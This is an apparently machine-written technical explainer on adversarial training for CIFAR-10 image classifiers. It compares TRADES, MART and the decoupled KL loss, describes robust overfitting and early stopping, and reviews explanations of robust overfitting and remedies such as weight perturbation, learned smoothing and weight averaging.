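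All these robust accuracies are probably too high, because they were measured with PGD. The released WRN-34-10 scored 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000, but 53.08% under AutoAttack. The strongest attack submitted to the public challenge for this network reduced its accuracy to 52.92%.

PGD can be more misleading at low β. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports training runs in which accuracy under PGD was far higher than under Square Attack, a sign of masked gradients. At β = 1, this happened in one of six runs on CIFAR-10 and in all ten on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A trainer who lowers β to recover clean accuracy should also check the result with attacks other than PGD.

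### MART: more weight on misclassified images

The TRADES penalty is zero whenever a network predicts the same probabilities for the clean and attacked images, even if it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.3. In that case, only the clean loss pushes the network towards the right answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether such images should be treated separately.

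A small adversarially trained network misclassified 13% of the clean training images. Retraining it without perturbing those images sharply reduced robust accuracy on the test set, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. For the misclassified images, the loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. Attacking them with a single step instead of ten made almost no difference, but adding a divergence penalty on them helped considerably, and more than the same penalty on correctly classified images.

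Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), builds this into the loss:

L = BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and PGD finds x′ by raising ordinary cross-entropy. The factor 1 − p_y(x) avoids a hard division into right and wrong answers. It is 0.1 for the image in the two-class example and 0.7 for one on which the network gives the correct class only 0.3, so an equal divergence counts seven times as much on the second image.

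Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p_y − ln(1 − m), where m is the highest probability of any wrong class. The first term raises the probability of the correct class, and the second lowers that of the most likely wrong class. In the two-class example, BCE is 1.022. With β at 5, the value Wang and colleagues used for their main comparisons, the penalty adds only 0.113. Under TRADES, the penalty made up more than nine tenths of the loss on the same image.

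MART has no separate clean loss, so its β controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy less directly than TRADES's β does. Wang and colleagues varied the weight from 0.5 to 50 and found that MART was more robust than TRADES across that range and less sensitive to the weight. Removing the factor 1 − p_y(x) from MART's loss, or replacing BCE with ordinary cross-entropy, lowered robust accuracy. With the best checkpoint of a WRN-34-10, MART scored 58.56% under 20-step PGD and TRADES scored 56.40%, with almost equal clean accuracy.

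MART's advantage may not hold under a stronger attack. With 500,000 extra unlabeled images and a WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues measured 65.04% robust accuracy under PGD for MART and 63.10% for the method of Carmon and colleagues, which uses the TRADES loss. On RobustBench, the released MART network scores 56.29% under AutoAttack and Carmon's scores 59.53%. That MART network isn't exactly the one in the PGD comparison, since its clean accuracy is 87.50% instead of 86.30%. The reversal is still too large to ignore, since MART goes from about two points ahead under PGD to about three points behind under AutoAttack.

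### The decoupled KL loss

The decoupled KL loss (2024) keeps the structure of TRADES and changes the divergence itself. Its starting point is that the KL divergence has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ · Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ (dⱼₖ − d′ⱼₖ)² + CE(p(x′), p(x))

Here dⱼₖ is the difference between the logits of classes j and k on the clean image, and d′ⱼₖ is the same difference on the attacked image. The squared term acts only on the clean logits and pulls their differences towards those of the attacked image. The cross-entropy term acts only on the attacked logits and uses the clean prediction as the target. The trainer holds the weights pⱼpₖ fixed when taking the gradient.

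Separating the two losses allows each to be changed on its own. The first change lets the squared term act on the attacked logits too, so that both sets of logits move towards each other. The idea comes partly from *knowledge distillation*, in which a network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The squared term normally has no effect there, because it could change only the teacher's logits, which are fixed.

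The second change is to the weights pⱼpₖ, which can be erratic because they depend on a single prediction. In the two-class example, the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but if the network gave the correct class 0.99, the weight would fall to about 0.01 and the squared term would almost vanish. The new loss computes the weights from the network's average predictions for the image's class, so one unusually confident or mistaken prediction matters less.

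RobustBench lists a decoupled KL network, a WRN-34-10 trained without extra images, that beats TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy. Much of the gain comes from adversarial weight perturbation, which the network also uses. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) introduced this technique. It shifts the network's weights slightly in a harmful direction at each update, so that training favours weights whose robustness survives small shifts.

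| WRN-34-10, no extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Decoupled KL loss with weight perturbation | 85.31% | 57.09% |

Weight perturbation accounts for about three points of the four-point gain in robust accuracy over TRADES, and the new loss adds 0.9. The true gain is probably slightly larger, because the TRADES figure was measured with a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The robust accuracy of Engstrom's l-infinity network falls by roughly four points for each extra colour level, and at that rate the difference in limits would change robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. Neither improvement reduced clean accuracy, so the trade-off in the beta sweep is specific to one training method.

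## Why does robust accuracy fall late in training, and what does early stopping recover?

An ordinary image classifier's accuracy on new images usually keeps improving slowly even after it classifies every training image correctly, so people tend to train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks instead undergo robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. The paper reports robust error, so lower figures are better.

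### The size of the fall

The main experiment repeated the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet of width 10 and perturbations limited to 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs with ten PGD steps per batch. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 after 100 epochs and to 0.001 after 150. Robust test error under ten-step PGD reached its lowest value, 43.2%, just after the first drop. It then climbed to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, a loss of 8.2 points of robust accuracy from the best point.

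The accompanying code release, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), includes logs of each epoch. The table shows four epochs from a run with a smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18, in which the learning rate dropped after 60 epochs.

| Epoch | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Clean error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last before the drop) | 54.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |
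| 61 (first after the drop) | 47.7% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| 65 (best) | 43.7% | 47.4% | 18.9% |
| 110 (last) | 36.1% | 51.9% | 16.7% |

Before the learning-rate drop, the network was about as robust on test images as on training images. The drop lowered robust test error by 4.5 points in a single epoch, and the best epoch came soon afterwards. Over the next 45 epochs, robust test error rose by the same 4.5 points, while robust training error fell by another 7.5. Clean test error also kept falling, so neither it nor robust training error would have shown that the network was becoming less robust on test images.

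Robust overfitting is smaller at the l2 limit of 0.5, where robust error rose from 28.4% at its best to 31.1% at the end of training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared l-infinity limits from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust overfitting was worse at the larger limits and fairly slight at 2/255. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, where robust error at 4/255 rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

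### The comparison with TRADES

Most of the advantage that TRADES showed over plain adversarial training in 2019 disappeared when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from plain training. The published TRADES network had a robust error of 43.4% under 20-step PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported 54.2% for plain training. The two networks had stopped training at different stages. The TRADES code lowers the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops training after 76, close to the point where robust error is usually lowest.

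The exact figures depend on the attack. The TRADES evaluation used 20 small PGD steps. Rice and colleagues normally used ten larger steps, which were slightly more effective.

| | Robust error, TRADES's 20-step PGD | Robust error, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, best checkpoint | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| TRADES, best checkpoint | 43.4% as published, 44.1% when repeated | 45.0% |
| Plain training, end of training | not reported | 51.4% |
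| TRADES, end of training | not reported | 50.6% |

Early-stopped plain training did slightly better than TRADES under either attack. The comparison also seems fair on network size. The paper gives its WideResNet's depth as 28, but the released code builds one with 34 layers, the same as the TRADES network.

TRADES suffers from robust overfitting too. According to the paper, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when training ran to the end, but those two figures probably come from different attacks. In the *robust overfitting* log, which gives results for both checkpoints under the ten-step attack, the error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%, or 5.6 points rather than 6.5. That increase is still far larger than the difference between TRADES and plain training at either stage, so in these experiments the choice of when to stop mattered more than the choice of method.

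Plain adversarial training looks slightly worse under AutoAttack. On RobustBench, the released early-stopped network is only 0.3 points more robust than the TRADES network, despite being twice as wide. Doubling the width lowered robust error by 1.4 points under PGD, so at equal width plain training would probably be slightly less robust than TRADES. That difference would still be small compared with the nine points between TRADES and the public model of Mądry and colleagues.

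### How to choose a checkpoint

Rice and colleagues selected the best checkpoints in these comparisons by measuring robust error on the test images after every epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest error. Using the same images to select and evaluate a checkpoint makes it look somewhat more robust than it is.

In the proper procedure, the trainer sets aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images at random and trains on the other 49,000. After each epoch, the trainer attacks the held-out images with ten-step PGD, counts how many the network still classifies correctly, and saves the weights if the count is the highest so far. At the end, the trainer tests the last saved copy once on the test images.

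For a PreAct ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set therefore lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points, which is too little to explain the 8.2-point fall in the main experiment.

When a network correctly classifies about half of a 1,000-image sample, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. The procedure therefore can't reliably separate two checkpoints that differ by half a point, but it can detect a fall of several points. In the released logs, an epoch of training took about 277 seconds and an attack on all 10,000 test images took about 52, so attacking 1,000 images would add roughly 2% to the time per epoch.

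Early stopping in these experiments meant running training to the end and then picking an early checkpoint. The best checkpoint usually comes soon after the first drop in the learning rate, so actually stopping training then could save nearly half of the computation.

This kind of selection is now routine. The benchmark protocol that Pan followed in 2026 chooses the checkpoint by attacking held-out images with ten-step PGD after every epoch. Selection is still needed with newer training tools. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent rule for updating weights, against attacks under several norms. Muon reached 40–44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, well ahead of the older rules, but in several runs the last checkpoint was still much less robust than the best one. The paper recommends early stopping based on robust accuracy on held-out images.

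Many papers now report results for both the best and final checkpoints, as *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) does for its own method and four others. Some recent methods lose almost no robust accuracy between the two. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for example, the proposed method had 51.00% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint and 50.71% at its final one.

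### Learning-rate schedules

Robust overfitting begins soon after a sudden drop in the learning rate, but it also appears, more gradually, under gentler schedules. Rice and colleagues found it under all four that they tried on the PreAct ResNet-18. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly, one followed a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule raised it from zero to 0.2 and brought it back down. Their best checkpoints also had lower robust accuracy than the best one from the sudden drop.

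The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the late fall in robust accuracy, since its best checkpoint was near the end of training. Extending it from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the last checkpoint worse.

Adjusting the sudden drop in learning rate made little difference either. The best robust error was 46.7% with the standard settings and between 46.9% and 47.4% when the drop came 10 to 40 epochs earlier. Starting at a rate of 0.5 raised it to 51.0%. The only improvement came from lowering the rate after the drop from 0.01 to 0.006, which gave 46.0%. With one run per setting and the checkpoint chosen on the test set, a gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

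A low learning rate may be enough to cause robust overfitting, even without a drop in the rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust overfitting began before any drop.

A short training schedule can work like early stopping. In one experiment with single-step training, 50 epochs of the cyclic schedule ended with a robust error of 53.2%, close to the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run. But the trainer has to guess the right length in advance, and a wrong guess leaves the network undertrained or overfitted.

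### Wider networks and double descent

Overfitting is often a sign that a model is too flexible for its data. Using a smaller model, the traditional remedy, often fails for modern neural networks because of a pattern called *double descent*. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again, so very large networks can have the lowest test error.

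Rice and colleagues found the same pattern when they adversarially trained WideResNets with width factors from 1 to 20. As width increased, the robust test error of the fully trained networks fell, rose and fell again, with the second descent starting at a width factor of about 5. At that size the networks were still far from fitting all the attacked training images, whereas in ordinary training the second descent usually begins at about the point where the network fits its training data.

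Greater width didn't prevent robust overfitting.

| Width factor | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 points |

Doubling the width improved both checkpoints, but the wider network still lost 7 points by the end. This is evidence against one common account of double descent, which treats longer training and larger networks as two ways of making a model more complex. If they were equivalent, longer training should eventually help, as adding width does, but it only hurt within the 200 epochs tested. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. The practical advice is to use the largest network the budget allows and still stop early.

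### Regularisation and extra data

Early stopping is one of several standard defences against overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested five others on the PreAct ResNet-18, each at the best of several strengths:

- l1 regularisation adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the loss.
- l2 regularisation penalises their squared size. It has nothing to do with the l2 perturbation limit.
- Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image.
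- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- The last method added 500,000 unlabeled images, which Carmon and colleagues had released with pseudo-labels, meaning labels assigned by an ordinary classifier.

| Method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training | Rise | Clean error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) | 0.2 | 18.2% |
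| l1 regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 | 15.4% |
| l2 regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 | 19.0% |
| Added unlabeled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 | 17.2% |

The published table gives the rise for l2 regularisation as 55.2, a misprint that repeats the final error. The correct rise is 8.8.

None of the five methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak l1 or l2 penalties didn't prevent overfitting. Strong ones did, but they constrained the network so much that it was less robust throughout training. Cutout worked best with squares 14 pixels wide, which cover about a fifth of the image, but robust error still rose gradually. Mixup reduced the decline in robustness, but its final clean error was 23.3%, about five percentage points higher than with early stopping.

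The table has no row for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained to the end without any remedy, so the size of each remedy's benefit is hard to judge. At its best checkpoint, this network had about 3.5 points more robust error than the wider one. If the same gap held at the end of training, its final robust error would have been about 55%. On that estimate, cutout lowered the final robust error by about six points, while l2 regularisation alone did not lower it.

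Combining these methods with early stopping didn't improve robust accuracy by much, but it may have improved clean accuracy. At their best checkpoints, l2 regularisation and cutout had about the same robust error as early stopping alone, but clean error was 3.3 points lower with l2 regularisation and 1.8 points lower with cutout. Rice and colleagues don't discuss this difference. The evidence for it is weak because there was only one run per method and the l2 results contain more than one printing error.

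Unlike the other methods, adding unlabeled images improved on early stopping alone. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the added images, so each epoch took twice as much computation. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than with early stopping alone and also lower than the 41.8% of the WideResNet with width factor 20. Clean error was also a point lower.

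The final figure of 47.1% reflects unstable robust test error late in training, rather than the severe robust overfitting it resembles. The error swung across a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, with no clear upward trend. The average over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 in the main experiment. Choosing a checkpoint was therefore still essential, because a network from an arbitrary late epoch could have been several points worse than the best one.

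### What early stopping costs in clean accuracy

The paper's appendix reports clean error at the same checkpoints, which shows how much clean accuracy a trainer gives up by stopping early on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Robust error, best to last | Clean error, best to last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, l-infinity limit | 43.2% to 51.4% | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| Plain, l2 limit | 28.4% to 31.1% | 11.3% to 11.0% |
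| Single-step, l-infinity limit | 53.7% to 59.8% | 13.6% to 12.4% |
| TRADES, l-infinity limit | 45.0% to 50.6% | 15.9% to 15.0% |

In each case, clean accuracy improved slightly while robust accuracy fell. Under the l-infinity limit, stopping plain adversarial training early lowered clean accuracy by half a point but kept robust accuracy 8.2 points higher. This is a much better tradeoff than raising beta from 1 to 6 in TRADES, which added about two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

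Early stopping can sacrifice more clean accuracy in a smaller network. In the PreAct ResNet-18 run whose learning rate dropped after 60 epochs, the best checkpoint had 2.2 points more clean error than the last one and 4.5 points less robust error. One CIFAR-10 run doesn't fit this pattern. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES at the l2 limit, clean error rose from 15.7% to 33.9% by the end. The best robust error in that run was 53.6%, almost twice that of plain adversarial training at the same limit. TRADES came with no settings for l2 training on CIFAR-10, so the ones used were probably unsuitable.

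The derivation of TRADES splits robust error into clean error and boundary error. In the main experiment, only boundary error was higher at the end of training than at the best checkpoint. At that checkpoint, the network misclassified 13.9% of test images without any attack (clean error) and another 29.3% only under attack (boundary error). By the end, clean error had fallen to 13.4% and boundary error had risen to 38.0%.

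## What causes robust overfitting, and what else prevents it?

Early stopping limits the damage from robust overfitting but doesn't explain why it happens. Ordinary training on the same images with the same networks produces little overfitting of this kind, so the cause must involve the attack. Researchers have variously blamed particular training images, the drop in the learning rate, the features the network relies on, where it ends up in weight space, and the training objective itself.

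### Hard images and overconfident labels

Adversarial training normally uses *one-hot* labels, which assign the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. Dong, Xu and colleagues argued in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that such labels are too confident for some attacked images. If a photo of a cat already lies close to the network's boundary between cats and dogs, an attack pushes it closer still, and the label should no longer give "cat" a probability of 100%. Late in training the network memorises these images anyway and becomes less robust on new ones. Dong and colleagues don't claim that CIFAR-10's own labels are wrong.

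They first showed that networks can memorise attacked images. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on randomly assigned labels learned to match those labels on almost every training image, even under PGD. They also trained two networks separately and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means that the networks agreed on the harder image in more than nine pairs out of ten. This suggests that some images are consistently hard. Neither result shows that memorising hard images lowers robust test accuracy.

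Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, came closer to testing that. They trained 60 ResNet-18s and 60 larger WRN-34-10s, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. The ResNet-18s all failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The WRN-34-10s all failed on only 1,559, so whether an image is "unlearnable" depends partly on the network. Lee and Chung then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robust overfitting in plain adversarial training got worse as the number of unlearnable images increased.

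They also proved that this can happen in a simplified two-layer network. Once the network has fitted the learnable images, the gradient comes almost entirely from the unlearnable ones, and the network can reduce their loss only by memorising noise. Robust test error tends to zero without unlearnable images, but even a small share of them keeps it near 50% or higher, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. The proof assumes that the network can't represent the feature it would need to learn these images, so it doesn't show that real networks fail for this reason.

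Further evidence comes from *adversarial distillation*, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images with one that was uncertain. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 40.68% with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one. These two teachers may have differed in other ways, but the same pattern held across a wide collection of public models. Teachers that were more uncertain on these images tended to produce better students, whereas more robust teachers tended to produce worse ones.

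### Images with a low loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Dong and colleagues, and said explicitly that they disagreed with them. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255 and left out images according to their loss under attack. Robust overfitting still occurred when they left out high-loss images just before it normally begins, but not when they left out low-loss images. They concluded that the harm comes from images on which the attack has become too weak to be worth learning from.

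The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the low-loss experiment, training ignores an image whenever its current loss is low, which limits how closely the network can fit any image, including a hard one it is starting to memorise. Yu and colleagues also found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped, which would include hard images that the network memorises late in training.

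The high-loss result is harder to reconcile with the hard-image account, because the high-loss images left out of training should have included many of those that Dong and colleagues blame. One possible explanation is that leaving images out shrinks the training set, which encourages overfitting. Lee and Chung avoided this problem by replacing images instead.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every image but raises any loss below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct class a probability of 22%, so the affected images include many that are far from easy. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that more than 40% of training images had a loss below 0.5 after the learning-rate drop in plain adversarial training, compared with 20% at the end of training with MLCAT.

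One version of MLCAT scales up the loss on each low-loss image to 1.5. It seems to work extremely well under 20-step PGD, with a best robust accuracy of 56.90% and a final one of 56.87%. Under AutoAttack, however, the same networks reach only 28.12% and 26.93%, far below plain adversarial training's 47.99% and 42.08%. Yu and colleagues intended this version only to test what causes robust overfitting. A second version, which shifts the weights to raise the loss on low-loss images, had a best accuracy of 50.70% and a final one of 50.32% under AutoAttack.

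### What changes when the learning rate drops

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, described adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. At a high learning rate the two are evenly matched, and robust test accuracy stays roughly level. Robust overfitting didn't occur when they kept the rate high to the end of training. Whichever epoch they chose for lowering the rate, robust test accuracy began to fall immediately, and larger reductions made the overfitting worse.

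In this account, PGD makes a network misclassify a cat as a dog by adding faint patterns that the network associates with dogs. The network can fit such fine detail only at a low learning rate, when it learns to treat the dog patterns in the training images as evidence of a cat. This raises robust accuracy on those images but makes real dogs easier to attack. Images of real dogs already contain dog patterns, so an attacker only has to strengthen them to make the network classify the dog as a cat.

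To test the first part, Wang and colleagues saved the attacked images that fooled a network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been dropped, and most of them if it had.

The second part implies that mistakes should reverse direction. If a network often mistook training cats for dogs before the drop, it should more often mistake test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the drop and was almost absent without one. This is better evidence than the existence of hard images, which gives no reason to expect a reversal.

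The account also predicts that robust overfitting should be mild at very small perturbation limits, where the attacker can add little, and at very large ones, where even a low learning rate doesn't let the network memorise what the attacker adds. Wang and colleagues found the worst overfitting at about 10/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* also reports less overfitting at larger limits, with robust accuracy falling from its best by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. But the best robust accuracy was also lower at the larger limits, and the network lost between 10% and 12% of it in each case, so the falls may be smaller partly because there was less accuracy to lose.

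### Features shared between classes

The same 2025 paper proposes that networks overfit by discarding features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels help rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of an automobile. Training with one-hot labels penalises that higher score, so once the loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

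To measure this, the paper records how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class, averages these contributions over attacked test images of each class, and adds up the positive cosine similarities between the class averages. In a run at 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Distillation, which gives the network softer labels, largely prevented the fall.

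However, the total doesn't track robustness closely. Robust accuracy was 36.9% at epoch 10 and 42.5% at the end, when the network shared far fewer features. The paper proves in a three-class linear model that a large enough perturbation limit makes training discard shared features even though they improve robust accuracy. In real networks the evidence is still correlational, and memorisation could be causing the loss of shared features.

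### Sharp minima

Wu and colleagues studied the *weight loss landscape*, which is how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. They shifted a network's weights in random directions and attacked the images again after each shift. Up to the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 103, the shifts barely changed the loss. At later checkpoints, they raised it more and more steeply, while the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened to 41 percentage points. Across several training methods, flatter landscapes were associated with smaller gaps.

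Dong and colleagues found some independent support for this. They tested four measures that might predict the gap on a set of networks that included some trained on random labels, and flatness in weight space was the most reliable. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the early-stopped network had the flattest landscape but wasn't the most robust on test images, because it was less robust on training images. The sharpness explanation also doesn't account for why adversarial training leads to sharp regions.

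### The training objective

A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that adversarial training shouldn't be a zero-sum game, in which the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. The trainer can reasonably minimise cross-entropy to reduce errors, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct answer. But a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the attacker can raise the loss without causing an error.

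Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. One permitted change to the image gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first change because its loss is higher (0.92 against 0.80), even though only the second makes the network misclassify the image.

This flaw is real, but it probably doesn't fully explain robust overfitting. The attack is poorly aimed from the first epoch, whereas robust test accuracy starts to fall only late in training. It also falls under ordinary PGD, which uses the same loss as training. At the best checkpoint, the thesis's alternative is only about as robust as plain adversarial training, so any advantage would have to appear later in training.

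### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the other explanations could describe parts of one process. In that process, a low learning rate lets the network fit hard images whose labels assign full confidence to one class. The network fits them by memorising faint patterns and relying less on features that classes share, and its robustness becomes sensitive to small changes in its weights. Low-loss images would then be partly a result of this memorisation. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, but the learning-rate and image-replacement experiments provide the strongest evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

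### Closing the gap and raising the peak

A remedy can reduce the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last, or raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, or both. Early stopping already avoids most of the drop, so for someone who uses it, only a better best checkpoint is a real gain. Wang and colleagues tested the main remedies, explained below, under the same conditions. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 and clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, with the change from plain adversarial training in brackets.

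| Method | ResNet-18, robust, best to final | ResNet-18, clean | WRN-34-10, robust, best to final | WRN-34-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51% to 42.31% | 81.61% | 51.94% to 45.87% | 86.38% |
| Weight perturbation | 50.09% to 49.85% | 81.11% (−0.5) | 53.32% to 53.38% | 85.63% (−0.8) |
| Learned smoothing | 49.82% to 49.37% | 84.06% (+2.5) | 53.59% to 53.55% | 87.45% (+1.1) |
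| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% to 49.09% | 82.04% (+0.4) | 52.88% to 50.56% | 85.97% (−0.4) |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% to 43.83% | 83.50% (+1.9) | 52.65% to 46.34% | 87.66% (+1.3) |
| Weight averaging with CutMix | 49.67% to 49.59% | 80.24% (−1.4) | 55.11% to 53.60% | 85.08% (−1.3) |
| ReBAT | 51.13% to 51.22% | 81.86% (+0.3) | 54.78% to 54.80% | 85.25% (−1.1) |

On the ResNet-18, weight averaging raises peak robust accuracy by 2.4 points, about as much as most of the other methods do, but robust accuracy still falls by 6.1 points after the peak.

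### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues' method attacks the weights as well as the images. Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD perturbs the batch of images as usual.
2. The training code shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. In each layer, the shift is limited to a small fraction of the size of the weights, 0.5% in the main experiments.
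3. The code computes the gradient at the shifted weights, using the perturbed images.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient.

Shifting the weights this way flattens the loss landscape. It adds only about 8% to training time, because it adds one pass through the network to the eleven that ten-step adversarial training already takes. The direction of the shift is essential, because random shifts had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the landscape equally, and by then they were making the network less robust.

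Most of the benefit comes from preventing robust accuracy from falling late in training, as *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also found. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with a PreAct ResNet-18, final accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.44% to 54.73%. Peak accuracy rose only from 52.79% to 55.39%, in a run with a smaller weight shift. Shifts that are too large lower the peak because the network must use some of its capacity to withstand them.

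Adding weight perturbation to TRADES on a WRN-34-10 raises AutoAttack accuracy by about three points and also raises clean accuracy slightly. The gain in clean accuracy isn't typical. With plain adversarial training on the same architecture, weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points.

### Learned smoothing

If overconfident labels cause robust overfitting, softening them should help. *Label smoothing* does this by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others, using the same amount for every image. In Dong and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18, it raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 49.02%, but accuracy at the end of training was still only 44.39%. Smoothing every label equally doesn't help much if only some of them are unsuitable.

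Learned smoothing, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes softer labels from a previously trained network. It combines self-distillation, in which the teacher has the same design as the student, with weight averaging. The distillation loss is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(student, label) + λ · KL(student/T, teacher/T)

where λ sets the teacher's influence and T, the *temperature*, divides the logits before they become probabilities. With two classes and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2. The student therefore learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible for each image. Averaging the student's weights over the later epochs smooths out differences between individual checkpoints.

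Learned smoothing nearly closes the gap on both networks in the table, and it is the only method there that does so while raising clean accuracy by at least a point on both. Dong and colleagues got a similar result in their own test on a ResNet-18, where AutoAttack accuracy was 50.42% at its best and 49.83% at the end, and clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was 1.1 points higher than with plain adversarial training. The method requires training a teacher first, and the choice of teacher matters. Lee and Chung found that a teacher taken from the end of an overfitted run made the student's overfitting worse.

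Dong and colleagues' temporal ensembling needs no separate teacher. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises the squared difference between that average and the current prediction. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden jump to high confidence. On the ResNet-18, this works about as well against attacks as learned smoothing, but on the WRN-34-10, robust accuracy still falls by 2.3 points.

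### Weight averaging and CutMix

The usual form of weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which takes no part in training. After each update, the code moves the copy slightly towards the current weights:

φ ← γφ + (1 − γ)θ

where θ stands for the current weights, φ for the averaged ones, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The average is often more robust than any single checkpoint, but once the checkpoints deteriorate, so does the average.

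*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) therefore combined averaging with methods that keep the checkpoints from deteriorating. The first was mixup, which reduces robust overfitting, and averaging helped more with it than with ordinary cropping. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image over another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, worked better still. With CutMix, the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising throughout training, and the best result without outside data was 60.07% at 8/255. An earlier version, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), also used generated images.

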